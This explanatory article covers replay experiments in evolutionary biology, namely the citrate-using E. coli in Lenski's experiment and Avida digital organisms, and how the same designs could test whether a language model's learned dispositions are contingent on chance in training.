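# Replaying AI training runs from a shared checkpoint to test whether learned dispositions are contingent

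## Replaying evolution and replaying training

In a replay experiment, researchers restart a process from a preserved earlier state, let chance events occur anew, and compare the new outcome with the old one. Evolutionary biologists developed the method to learn whether a trait was likely to evolve or arose in one population by chance. The method also suits machine learning, because developers save copies of a model while it trains and can restart training from any of them.

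A released language model is usually the product of one long training run. Suppose the model reliably refuses harmful requests, or flatters its users. Its developers can measure that tendency precisely by testing the model on thousands of prompts, but they can't tell from one model whether the same data and method would produce the tendency again or whether it came from the luck of that run. To find out, researchers need to know the run-to-run variation, meaning the differences between separately trained models rather than between one model's repeated answers. An outcome is contingent to the extent that it depends on chance events or earlier steps that could have gone otherwise.

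### Gould's tape and two senses of contingency

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made contingency a central topic in evolutionary biology with *Wonderful Life*, a 1989 book about the Cambrian fossils of the Burgess Shale. Gould proposed a thought experiment called "replaying life's tape", in which we rewind the history of life to some point in the past, erase everything that came after, and let it run again. He expected a very different living world each time. His main example was the loss of most of the animal forms that arose in the early Cambrian. One of the few survivors was *Pikaia*, the first known chordate and possibly an ancestor of the vertebrates. The same forms would survive every replay if they were simply better adapted, but if the extinction was closer to a lottery among equally well-adapted forms, some replays would have no *Pikaia* and perhaps no humans.

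The philosopher John Beatty (2006) pointed out in *Replaying Life's Tape* that Gould described the experiment in two incompatible ways. In some passages, Gould replays the tape from an identical starting point. In others, he alters an early event very slightly and follows the consequences. Beatty drew a separate sense of contingency from each. In the unpredictability sense, one starting point can lead to several outcomes, so it does not determine the result. In the causal-dependence sense, different starting points lead to different outcomes, so the result required a particular past.

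Beatty's example of an outcome without causal dependence is a marble at the bottom of a bowl. It could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, so its position doesn't show where it started. Whales, by contrast, still carry a trace of their four-legged ancestors. Like fish, they have no legs, but they have rudimentary pelvises, which natural selection has not completely erased.

Beatty also combined the two senses, so that in a contingent sequence the earlier states are necessary or nearly necessary for the outcome but not sufficient for it. In American Scientist (2017), the biologist Zachary Blount quotes a plainer version from Beatty, in which the future depends on "a particular past that was not bound to happen, but did".

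Both halves of that definition matter, because an outcome can depend on its past and still be practically inevitable. Wong, in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability*, illustrates this with a bowl with two wells, left and right. A marble settles in the well on the side where it is released. If the person holding the marble is right-handed and nearly always releases it on the right, the result depends on the point of release but is hardly in doubt. Wong therefore defines contingency as a probability, so that an outcome is contingent if its probability lies strictly between 0 and 1 within a stated range of scenarios. The range is essential to the claim because, in machine learning, a disposition might be almost certain across random restarts with one dataset but quite uncertain across datasets.

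Scholars disagree about which experiment Gould meant. In their review of the experimental evidence, *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018), Blount, Lenski and Losos think he leaned towards the altered version. Beatty, in a later essay also titled *Replaying Life's Tape*, argues for the identical one. Altering the past requires outside intervention, which Beatty compares to a miracle, and doesn't explain how the small initial difference arose. A restart from the same point lets chance produce the difference. Beatty has good textual support, since Gould wrote that his "key experiment" began with the Burgess animals intact and repeated the extinction "from the same starting point". Experimenters can use identical restarts to measure how often an outcome arises, and an altered restart to test the influence of one chosen event.

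### Path dependence

The philosopher Eric Desjardins brought the two senses together in an account of path dependence. In a doctoral thesis, *Historicity in biology* (2009), Desjardins took the capacity to retain information from the past to be the most fundamental property of historical processes. Ereshefsky and Turner (2019), in *Historicity and explanation*, report the three conditions that Desjardins later set for history to matter:

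- There are several possible past states.
- There are several possible outcomes.
- The probability of a given outcome changes with the historical conditions that actually occurred.

Ereshefsky and Turner use a small example to show how each chance step in a process changes what can follow. A process starts at A and moves to B1 or B2, each with probability 0.5. From B1 it moves to C1 or C2, also with probability 0.5 each. At A, the probability of C1 is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If something lowers the chance of reaching B1 to 0.2, the probability of C1 falls to 0.1. Once the process has reached B1, the probability of C1 is 0.5. If it reaches B2 instead, C1 can no longer occur.

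Path dependence in this sense is broader than sensitivity to initial conditions, because later events can make two histories diverge even if they begin in the same state. It is also stricter than some uses of the term in economics. Wong describes a process in which early choices change the probabilities of the intermediate stages, but every route ends at the same place. Desjardins's second condition excludes that case. Ereshefsky and Turner note that Desjardins set no threshold for how improbable a contingent outcome must be, so an outcome with a probability of 0.95 can still depend on history.

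Earlier steps matter in evolution partly because of epistasis, in which the effect of a mutation depends on the other mutations present. Karkare, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon*, studied 24 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* after 8,000 generations in environments containing lactose. In 16 populations, mutations that disable a repressor of the lactose-processing genes had become common. The researchers detected none in the other eight, even though such mutations arise often and benefit the ancestral strain. Those eight populations probably did not just need more time, since the mutation took over in 91.5 per cent of simulated populations that were much smaller than the real ones. When the researchers inserted the mutation into bacteria from the eight populations, it gave no benefit and was often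 harmful, because of other mutations those populations had already acquired.

The eight populations still reached the same fitness as the rest, so evolution repeated itself in fitness but not in the repressor gene. Blount and colleagues found the same pattern in many experiments, where replicate populations tend to reach similar overall fitness but diverge more in the underlying traits and genes.

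Writers on machine learning use "path dependence" to mean that a final model's behaviour is sensitive to the details of its training. Some arguments about AI alignment depend on this property.

### Three replay designs and the measure of potentiation

Gould's experiment, which he thought impossible, can be done at laboratory scale because some microbes survive freezing and resume growth when thawed. Blount and colleagues distinguish three designs for such experiments.

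In a parallel replay experiment, initially identical populations evolve under identical conditions, usually at the same time. The best-known example is the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, which Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli* descended from a single clone. Because the populations start with the same genes and live in the same environment, any differences that emerge between them must come from chance events.

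An analytic replay experiment examines an outcome that has already appeared in one population. Researchers revive samples from several points in that population's history, let each evolve again many times, and count how often the outcome returns. If it returns only from later samples, something that happened between the earlier and later samples made it more likely. Blount and co-workers devised this method after one of Lenski's 12 populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate.

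In a historical difference experiment, populations first acquire different histories, either by chance under the same conditions or by living in different environments. Researchers then move them to the same environment and observe whether the differences persist. In an early example, Travisano and co-workers took clones from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each, and grew them on maltose for 1,000 generations. The clones varied greatly in their initial fitness on maltose, but their descendants rapidly converged.

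Parallel replay is the most common design. Of the 51 studies that Blount and colleagues surveyed, 35 used it, 14 used some form of historical difference experiment, and five used analytic replay. These counts add up to more than 51 because a few studies combined designs.

Analytic replays measure potentiation. *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms* (Ferguson and Ofria, 2023) defines it as the probability that a particular trait evolves from a given starting genotype. More generally, the potentiation of an outcome O at a state s is the probability P(O | s) that a run started from s reaches O. If *k* of *n* replays started from s reach O, the estimated potentiation is *k*/*n*. In the branching example above, the potentiation of C1 is 0.25 at A, 0.5 at B1 and 0 at B2, so the step from A to B1 doubled it.

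A potentiating event need not produce the outcome itself. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) contrasts it with an actualizing event, such as the final mutation that turns a failed solution into a working one. The actualizing event is often easy to find in the record because it comes immediately before the outcome. Potentiating events may occur much earlier and may cause no visible change at the time.

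Ferguson and Lalejini also describe when an analytic replay is worth running. If 50 populations start from the same state and all 50 reach the outcome, the starting state was already fully potentiated and there is little history to explain. If only one of the 50 does so, that population probably went through a rare series of events that raised its chances. Potentiation can fall as well as rise. It also depends on the time allowed, so they recommend that every computational replay end at the same total age as the original. If the original ran for 1,000 generations, a replay from generation 300 should run for 700 more.

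### How a training run works

A neural network turns an input into an output by means of its weights, numbers that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. Large language models have billions of them. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. At each step the training program takes a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. It then works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. In its simplest form the rule is

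w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t), B(t))

Here w(t) stands for the weights at step t, B(t) for the batch and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L points in the direction of fastest increase in the loss, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Each step starts from the previous step's weights, so a different batch at one step shifts the starting point of every later step. The rule alone does not show whether that shift grows, shrinks or makes no difference to behaviour.

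A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step, and it serves as the frozen sample. Resuming a run exactly usually requires more than the weights, because most current versions of gradient descent also keep running averages of recent gradients. Evolutionary computing has a similar problem. Ferguson and Lalejini recommend saving the complete state of a population where possible, since replays from partial samples give biased results.

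Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Post-training then shapes how it behaves towards users. This usually includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

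These stages give a model its dispositions. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way, such as refusing harmful requests, over a defined range of situations. One refusal does not establish a disposition, and a tendency to refuse requests about weapons may not extend to requests about fraud. Ferguson and Lalejini require the outcome of a replay to be defined well enough that researchers can detect it in other populations. A disposition must be defined equally well before researchers can count the runs that produce it.

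### What a new seed changes

Computers generate their random numbers with a formula that yields the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number. That number is the seed. In a run from scratch, the seed fixes both the initial weights and the data order, which is the sequence in which the model meets its training examples. When several runs start from one checkpoint, they share their starting weights, but a new seed can still change the following:

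- Data order. The program shuffles the examples differently, so each batch has different contents and arrives at a different time.
- Dropout. Some training methods switch off a random selection of the network's units at each step, to keep the model from relying too heavily on any of them.
- Newly added weights. Developers often attach new parts to a trained model, such as an output layer for sorting texts into categories, and give them random initial values.
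- Sampled answers. In reinforcement learning the model draws its answers at random from the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations. The answers it happens to draw determine what receives a reward, which changes the weights and so the answers it is likely to draw next.

Not all of these apply to every run. In fine-tuning without dropout or added weights, the seed mainly changes the data order. Two runs with the same seed can also diverge unless the software enforces a fixed order of operations, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, with slightly different rounding.

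The three laboratory designs have the following counterparts in training.

| Design | In evolution | In training | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel replay | Identical populations evolve under the same conditions | Several runs start from one checkpoint with the same data and settings but different seeds | How often the outcome recurs |
| Analytic replay | Populations restart from samples frozen at several points in one history | Sets of runs start from several checkpoints of one run, each with a new seed | When the outcome became likely |
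| Historical difference experiment | Populations with different pasts move to one environment | Models with different earlier training receive the same further training | Whether the earlier differences persist |

Beatty's distinction also applies to training. Runs that share a checkpoint, data and settings but use different seeds correspond to the identical version of Gould's experiment. Wong calls it "somewhat of a mystery" why mutation and drift should turn out differently if the conditions are identical. In training, the experimenter supplies the difference by choosing a new seed. For the altered version, the experimenter keeps the seed and changes one thing, for example by removing a set of documents from the data. Ferguson and Lalejini use the term "engineered replay" for any replay whose starting state or settings differ from the original's.

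## Citrate-eating bacteria: replays from frozen ancestors

Lenski's Long-Term Evolution Experiment began as a parallel replay of 12 populations. Only one has evolved the ability to feed on citrate, and researchers used its frozen samples to find out why.

The bacteria live in flasks of a simple liquid medium in which the supply of glucose, a sugar, limits their growth. Every day, laboratory staff move one hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, where the cells multiply a hundredfold in between six and seven generations. Every 500 generations, or about 75 days, they freeze a sample of each population, which also lets researchers compare bacteria from different generations side by side. Cells of the founding strain do not exchange genes, so new variants arise only by mutation.

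### What repeated and what did not

Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, lists many changes that occurred in all 12 populations. Fitness, which researchers measure by growing evolved bacteria in competition with the ancestor, rose quickly at first and then more slowly. All 12 populations evolved faster growth on glucose, a shorter delay before growth after each transfer, and larger cells. All lost the ability to feed on ribose, another sugar, through similar DNA deletions. At least three genes acquired mutations in every population, while most genes acquired none in any. This pattern points to natural selection, because chance alone would have scattered the mutations across the genome.

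The exact mutations were much less repeatable. Even when the same gene changed in several populations, the position and type of the change almost always differed. Four populations evolved faulty DNA repair, which raised their mutation rates. One population also split into two types that have coexisted since before generation 6,000. One type grows better on glucose, and the other survives better once the glucose runs out, partly by feeding on the remains of the first.

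The populations also differed in how well they grew on foods not in their flasks. After 2,000 generations, their growth varied about a hundred times more on maltose and lactose than on glucose, so a researcher who tested them only on glucose would have judged them nearly the same.

### Adaptation, chance and history

Travisano and colleagues made use of these hidden differences in their 1995 experiment on maltose. Because they had founded three populations from each clone, they could divide the evolution that followed into three parts:

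- Adaptation is the change in the average across all the populations.
- Chance is the variation among populations founded from the same clone.
- History is the variation among groups founded from different clones, beyond what chance would produce.

In an invented example of the division, clones A, B and C start with different fitness on maltose, and each founds three populations. The table gives two possible results.

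| Founding clone | Fitness at the start | Final fitness if history is erased | Final fitness if history persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 | 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 | 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 |

In both cases the overall average rises from 0.9 to 1.4, so adaptation accounts for a gain of 0.5. The effect of chance is also the same, because populations from the same clone have a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1.

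The results differ only in the group averages. If history is erased, all three groups average 1.4, and nobody could tell from the final fitness which clone founded which population. If history persists, the averages are 1.1, 1.4 and 1.7, with a variance of 0.09. A little of that variance may be luck, since the average of three populations also fluctuates. The estimate of history therefore subtracts the part that chance would contribute:

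variance due to history = variance of the group averages − (variance due to chance ÷ populations per group)

This gives a variance of 0.09 − 0.01/3, or about 0.087, and a standard deviation of 0.29. The founding clones had a standard deviation of 0.3, so nearly all of their original difference remains.

Researchers need several populations from each clone, because with only one they could not separate chance from history. They also have to measure each population more than once, or they will count measurement error as chance.

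In the real experiment, fitness on maltose behaved much like the "erased" case. Cell size, which is only weakly related to fitness, kept more of the effects of chance and history. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports an experiment in which history affected viruses' genes but not their observable traits. History can therefore matter for one trait but not for another in the same organisms.

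### The appearance of citrate users

The medium in the flasks also contains citrate, with about 12 molecules for every molecule of glucose. Citrate helps the bacteria take up iron, but they need far less of it for that. The high concentration comes from a 1950 recipe that was written for a different kind of experiment and that later laboratories left unchanged. *E. coli* can break citrate down inside the cell, but it normally can't bring citrate in when oxygen is present. Microbiologists use this inability to help identify the species. Before the citrate users appeared in Lenski's laboratory, only one spontaneous mutant that could take up citrate in the presence of oxygen had been reported in the scientific literature.

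In January 2003 the flask holding a population called Ara–3 became cloudier than the others. Cloudiness had always meant contamination before, so the laboratory discarded the culture and restarted the population from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within weeks the flask was cloudy again. This time the researchers tested the cells and found *E. coli* growing on citrate. The cells carried two mutations that distinguished Ara–3 from the other 11 populations, which ruled out contamination.

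Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski then searched older samples for the first citrate users. They found none among the clones they tested from generation 31,000 or earlier. Citrate users made up about 0.5 per cent of the population at generation 31,500 and 19 per cent at 32,500, but only about 1 per cent at 33,000. The researchers suspect that a competing lineage acquired a mutation that improved its growth on glucose and almost displaced the citrate users. These early users grew so poorly on citrate that they had little advantage. Their descendants later acquired mutations that improved citrate use, and the population grew to several times its former size.

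### Two explanations and three sets of replays

By that time each population had produced billions of mutations in a genome only about 4.6 million DNA letters long, so any ordinary change to a single letter would have occurred many times in every flask. The three researchers considered two explanations for why the trait had taken so long to appear and had appeared only once.

According to the rare-mutation explanation, growth on citrate required one extremely unlikely event, such as a particular rearrangement of the chromosome. That event would have been equally unlikely in every generation, so replays should succeed at the same low rate whichever sample they start from. According to the contingency explanation, the mutation could not occur, or had no effect, until the population had acquired certain other mutations, so replays from later samples should succeed more often than those from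 earlier ones.

Blount, Borland and Lenski published three sets of replays in 2008, all of them starting from clones that could not use citrate.

| Experiment | Conditions | Replays | Replays with citrate users | Generation of the successful clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Daily transfers as in the original, for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | 30,500; 31,500; 32,500 (two) |
| Second | Plates with citrate as the carbon source, for 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000 (four); 32,500 |
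| Third | The same kind of plates with many more cells, for 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 (two); 27,000 (two); 31,000; 31,500; 32,000 (two) |

The first experiment used three clones from each of 12 time points, from the ancestor to generation 32,500. To guard against mix-ups, the researchers added a variant of each clone with a harmless marker, which made six replays per time point. For the third experiment, they took 20 clones from each of 13 time points and grew ten cultures of each clone, along with 200 cultures of the ancestor.

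To test the pattern, the researchers calculated the average generation of the successful clones and compared it with the averages from a million random reshufflings of the results. In the first experiment, the successful clones came on average from generation 31,750, compared with 24,917 expected by chance. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The second experiment gave a stronger result. The third was the largest but gave the weakest result, with about an 8 per cent probability of arising by chance. This was mainly because one clone from generation 20,000 produced citrate users twice. The three experiments combined would give such a pattern by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

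The first experiment also gives a rough estimate of potentiation, the probability of reaching the outcome from a given state. None of the 42 replays from generation 30,000 or earlier produced citrate users, compared with four of the 30 from later samples. Even a potentiated population usually failed to evolve citrate use within 3,700 generations. That is a short test for the ancestor, because the original population needed more than 30,000 generations. The other 11 populations started from the same state and ran for much longer, and Blount and colleagues note in their 2018 review that none had evolved growth on citrate after more than 65,000 generations.

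The researchers also tried to measure the mutation rate directly. They examined a total of 8.4 trillion ancestral cells across the third experiment and a follow-up, and found no citrate users. They also found none among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations. Finding no mutants puts an upper limit on the rate. If a sample should contain three mutants on average, the chance of seeing none is about 5 per cent, so the ancestral rate is probably below 3 ÷ (8.4 × 10¹²), or 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation.

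Two of 280 new cultures grown from clones already known to be potentiated produced citrate users, a rate of about 6.6 × 10⁻¹³. With only two successes, the uncertainty range includes rates below the upper limit for the ancestor. The timing of the successes in the replays is better evidence for contingency than this comparison. A further test ruled out the simpler explanation that later bacteria mutated more in general. An unrelated mutation, which restores growth on the sugar arabinose, was equally common in the ancestor and the potentiated clones.

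### What the earlier mutations changed

*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) identified the mutation that produced the trait. The *E. coli* gene *citT* encodes a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally silent when oxygen is present. In Ara–3, a copying error duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters. This placed a second copy of *citT* next to a promoter (a DNA sequence that switches on nearby genes) that works when oxygen is present. When the researchers built the same arrangement into a potentiated clone, the clone began to grow on citrate, though very weakly.

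They also placed most of the clones from the 2008 replays on the population's family tree, which had three branches that coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before the trait evolved. In the replays, 8 of 37 clones from the branch where the trait originally arose produced citrate users, compared with 2 of 55 and 2 of 97 from the other two branches. The researchers concluded that at least two earlier mutations had made the trait more likely to evolve, one before the branches separated and another within the successful branch.

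Those earlier mutations could have made the duplication more likely, or more useful once it occurred. To distinguish between these possibilities, the team gave bacteria from different backgrounds many copies of the new gene arrangement. The ancestor and the clones from the two less successful branches grew slowly and erratically on citrate, while the clone from the successful branch grew well. This is strong evidence that the earlier mutations made the duplication more useful, an interaction called epistasis, though it doesn't exclude some effect on the mutation rate.

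The researchers then examined 19 citrate users that had evolved in the replays. All had mutations affecting *citT*, but the type of mutation varied. Eight had duplications similar to the original, though no two had the same boundaries. Six had a mobile piece of DNA inserted near the gene, and several of the others had larger rearrangements. The replays therefore reproduced the trait and the gene involved, but not the exact mutation.

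Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, tested whether the mutation would have helped the bacteria if it had occurred earlier. They inserted one active copy of *citT* into the ancestor and into clones from many points in the population's history. Each modified strain then competed with a matching strain without the active copy, under the conditions of the original experiment.

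The effect on fitness changed direction twice. In the ancestor and some early clones, the active gene raised fitness by about 1.7 per cent, although the margin of error reached zero. In the main lineage, it lowered fitness by about 5.4 per cent between generations 10,000 and 20,000, made almost no difference by generations 25,000 to 27,000, and raised fitness by about 2.4 per cent from generation 29,000. It lowered fitness by more than 20 per cent in some clones on side branches. The researchers examined two of these clones closely and found that the active gene greatly lengthened the delay before growth resumed after a transfer.

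These results complicate the idea that the population slowly accumulated the mutations it needed to use citrate. The ancestor may already have benefited slightly from the first step toward citrate use. But early in the experiment, many mutations improved growth on glucose by much more, and bacteria carrying them would have outcompeted any weak citrate users. Some of the mutations that spread in this period made citrate use harmful. Later mutations reversed the harm, and by then improvements on glucose had become smaller. Citrate use was now among the most beneficial changes still available, so bacteria with the ability could survive long enough to get better at it.

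Leon and colleagues have candidates for the mutations responsible, but they have not tested all of them separately. One candidate, a change in the metabolic gene *nadR*, occurred at about the time citrate use became harmful. All 12 populations have mutations in this gene, so some of the others may have entered a similar state.

### The dispute over direct selection

In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* (2016), Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich challenged the claim that the trait depends on a long history. They grew several strains of *E. coli* with citrate as the only food, or with citrate and a little glucose or glycerol. In the flasks with extra food, they transferred the cultures weekly instead of daily, so the bacteria spent days with only citrate left to eat. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some after as few as 12 generations.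 The ancestral strain from Lenski's experiment produced such mutants in six of 12 flasks within nine weeks.

The mutants the team sequenced had the same kinds of change as Ara–3, with extra copies of *citT* and a new promoter beside it. Van Hofwegen and co-workers concluded that the rarity of the trait was "an artifact of the experimental conditions". They argued that daily transfers repeatedly removed the early mutants, which were slow to resume growth and had only a brief advantage each day, after the glucose ran out.

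Leon and colleagues accept that the conditions matter greatly, but dispute the conclusion. When the bacteria have no other food, even very poor use of citrate is a large advantage. A long delay before growth does little harm if the competitors cannot grow, and mutations that improve growth on glucose no longer interfere. The weekly flasks therefore remove the obstacles that made the trait depend on history in the original experiment.

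This reply does not explain all the results, because two of the three sets of replays in 2008 also offered the bacteria only citrate, and the ancestor still produced no citrate users. Unlike those plates, the flasks in which the ancestral strain succeeded received fresh glucose or glycerol every week, which gave the cells repeated chances to multiply and mutate. Neither group has shown whether that difference explains the conflicting results.

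Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, renewed the objection with a calculation. To use citrate fully, Lenski's strain needs an active *citT* and a mutation that switches on a second transporter, which recovers molecules the cell loses when it takes in citrate. They estimated the probabilities of these two changes at about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, or 10⁻¹⁴ for both together. By their count, about 10¹⁴ cells had lived in the experiment before the trait appeared, so one success is about what we would expect by chance.

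The calculation assigns the same probability to every generation, so it is a version of the rare-mutation explanation and does not explain why the replays succeeded only from later samples. Minnich and Hovde also point out that Lenski's strain has a broken copy of a gene that normally controls the second transporter. The gene works in another common laboratory strain, and they think all 12 flasks would soon have evolved citrate use if Lenski had chosen that strain. If they are right, the outcome depended on which strain Lenski picked in 1988. That is also contingency in Beatty's causal-dependence sense, but it lies in the choice of ancestor rather than in the 30,000 generations that followed.

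Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the outcome. The ancestral strain's mutants in the weekly flasks used citrate only weakly, and the team did not continue those cultures long enough for them to improve. In Lenski's flasks, the trait became visible only after strong citrate users had multiplied. Weak ones may have arisen in other populations and died out unnoticed. Counting every weak citrate user in a replay therefore measures a different probability from counting only populations in which citrate users take over.

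The two sets of results are compatible if potentiation depends on both the state and the regime, meaning all the conditions under which the replay runs. The probability P(O | s) should then be written P(O | s, R). For the same ancestor, it can be very low with daily transfers and around one half with weekly ones. In machine learning, the regime includes the training data, reward method, learning rate and run length. If a model's tendency to flatter users fails to return in ten replays with one reward method, that is evidence of contingency under that method only. The same checkpoint might produce the flattery almost every time with another method.

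## Digital organisms: replays from complete records

The laboratory froze the citrate population only every 500 generations, so researchers could narrow down when the trait became likely but could not test each mutation as it arose. They can test each mutation in digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate, compete and evolve by natural selection, as bacteria do. The software can record every ancestor, and researchers can reproduce a whole run from its random seed.

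### How Avida works

Much of this research uses Avida, a software platform that Chris Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began developing in 1993. Each organism in Avida has a genome, which is a list of simple instructions, and a simulated processor that carries them out in order. The instructions move numbers between a few memory slots called registers, compare them, do arithmetic, or help the organism reproduce. Ofria and Wilke explain in *Avida* that every instruction has a defined effect wherever it appears. A mutation therefore can't cause a syntax error, though it can make a program useless.

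Copying errors change, add or delete instructions. Offspring usually overwrite other organisms, so programs that reproduce faster become more common. Researchers can reward a task with extra processing time, which lets organisms that perform it reproduce sooner, but the researchers don't choose which organisms survive.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues rewarded digital organisms for performing nine logic functions, and 23 of 50 populations evolved the hardest one. In one of these populations, they used the complete record to trace the most common final program back through 344 genetic changes to the first ancestor. The hardest function appeared at step 111. The mutation at step 110 had destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half, but reversing it in the program from step 111 eliminated the hardest function.

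That test shows that the finished program depended on a mutation that was harmful when it arose, but not how likely the function was to evolve before and after the mutation. Measuring that requires replays, which are easy to set up in Avida. Before starting them, researchers can rerun an interesting population from its original seed with more detailed recording, as Ferguson and Lalejini recommend.

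### A task that requires learning

Ferguson and Ofria chose associative learning, the ability to link a signal to the correct action, for their 2023 study of potentiation. Each organism moves along a path where it must go forward, turn left or turn right at every position. After a mistake, it must go backward before it can try again. The organism can read a number, or cue, that indicates the correct action at its current position.

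The cue for forward is always 0 and the cue for backward is always −1, so evolution can build the right responses into the genome. The cues for left and right are positive numbers that the software draws at random when each organism is born, so no genome can contain them and the organism has to learn during its life which is which.

The paths in this study always had a left turn before the first right turn. An organism could therefore store the first positive number it met as the cue for left, and treat any other positive number as the cue for right. A simpler strategy was error correction, in which the organism always turned the same way and backed up when that failed, but each mistake brought a penalty and a delay. Each additional correct move or avoided mistake raised fitness by 25 per cent, so organisms that learned the cues had a large advantage.

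Ferguson and Ofria started 200 populations from the same ancestor, which could only reproduce. Each population held up to 3,600 organisms and evolved for about 3,600 generations. The researchers then put the most common program from each population through 100 trials and classified its behaviour.

| Behaviour | Result in the 100 trials | Populations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Handled more than 90 per cent of positions correctly in every trial | 16 |
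| Bet-hedged learning | Learned in some trials but made little progress in others | 15 |
| Error correction | Always managed one kind of turn but not the other, in every trial | 140 |
| Bet-hedged error correction | Corrected errors in some trials but made little progress in others | 2 |
| Mixed | Learned in some trials and corrected errors in others | 3 |
| Low activity | Made too little progress to fit another class | 24 |

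The ancestor's potentiation for learning was therefore about 16/200, or 8 per cent. Only programs that learned in every trial counted as learners. Including the bet-hedged learners would have raised the figure to 15.5 per cent.

### Coarse and fine replays

For each population that evolved learning, the researchers traced the lineage of the most common final program. Each step in a lineage is a genetic difference between a parent and its offspring, usually a single mutation. Replays take a lot of computing time, so the researchers chose only four lineages. Lineages A, B and C reached stable learning in the fewest steps. D was the shortest lineage that had used error correction before it evolved learning.

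The researchers began with a coarse search, running 50 replays from every 50th step up to step 1,000. Each replay started from a single organism and ran for the time remaining in the original experiment. They then found the stretch of 50 or 100 steps with the largest rise in potentiation and ran 50 replays from every step within it.

Fifty replays give only a rough estimate. If the true probability is *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/50), or about 7 percentage points when *p* is one half. The difference between two neighbouring steps then has a standard error of about 10 points, so small changes from one step to the next may be sampling error. Ferguson and Ofria examined a mutation in detail only if potentiation rose by at least 25 points.

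### Lineage A

In lineage A, potentiation stayed near the ancestor's 8 per cent for most of the first 400 steps. It reached 20 per cent at step 400, 44 per cent at step 450 and 84 per cent at step 500. From these coarse results, the lineage seems to have moved steadily towards learning.

In the fine replays, potentiation changed less regularly. It first rose above 50 per cent at step 432, then fell to 20 per cent by step 480. At step 484 a mutation raised it to 92 per cent, and it stayed high. Learning did not appear until step 537.

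| Step | Change in the program | Effect at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 432 | A mutation adds an instruction that compares two numbers | None |
| 484 | A mutation makes an important instruction in the main loop redundant | None |
| 516 | A right turn replaces the redundant instruction | The organism gets a little further along the path |
| 525 | The program begins to use the comparison from step 432, but wrongly assumes that one particular cue is always the larger | The organism learns only when the assumption happens to hold, about half the time |
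| 537 | A different comparison removes the assumption | The organism learns in every trial |

The mutation at step 484 helped because the program no longer needed the original instruction, so a later mutation could replace it with a useful turn without breaking anything. Before step 484, only two of about 56 million possible pairs of mutations would have produced a learner. Afterwards nine would have, and those learners would have been thousands of times fitter. Such pairs were still very rare, and the lineage reached learning through the smaller improvements at steps 516 and 525.

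The program at step 432 also had a section that could store the cue for a left turn, which would have been useful for learning. But nothing used the stored cue, so natural selection did not preserve the section. Later mutations broke it, and a replacement then had to evolve. Ferguson and Ofria think the loss explains why potentiation fell before step 484.

Nobody watching the population could have recognised either mutation as important when it arose, because neither changed fitness or behaviour. The most important mutations in the other lineages had no common sign either:

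- In lineage B, the largest rise was from 44 to 80 per cent. The mutation was immediately beneficial because it kept the program out of an endless loop. Learning appeared 91 steps later.
- In lineage C, a mutation raised potentiation by 64 points even though it destroyed the organism's partial ability to learn. It replaced a comparison that worked only half the time with one that later became part of a reliable method. Learning appeared after 26 steps.
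- In lineage D, potentiation rose by 50 points with no noticeable effect on fitness, and learning appeared only eight steps later.

### Why successful lineages must show a rise

Ferguson and Ofria replayed only lineages that had evolved learning, and they acknowledge that this choice could bias the results. Potentiation in such a lineage starts at about 8 per cent and has to end near 100 per cent, because the last replays start from organisms that already learn. The rise is therefore not a discovery in itself, since it would appear whatever caused the lineage to succeed.

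The reason is that, by a basic property of probability, the average potentiation after the next event, taken over all possible continuations of a run, equals the potentiation before it. In the earlier branching example, the first step changes the potentiation of C1 to either 0.5 or 0 with equal chance, which averages to the original 0.25. Similarly, 16 of the 200 populations ended with a potentiation of about 100 per cent and 184 with one near zero, so the average was still 8 per cent. Potentiation therefore rises in replays of only the 16 and falls in replays of only the 184.

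The replays can show whether potentiation rose through hundreds of small changes or in larger jumps. In all four lineages, a single step accounted for between 36 and 64 points of the rise. Even this finding needs some caution, because the researchers also selected the organisms within each population. When the mutation at step 484 arose, its carrier was one of as many as 3,600 organisms and could easily have died without offspring. Every replay from that step started with the carrier alone, so the mutation had no established competitors.

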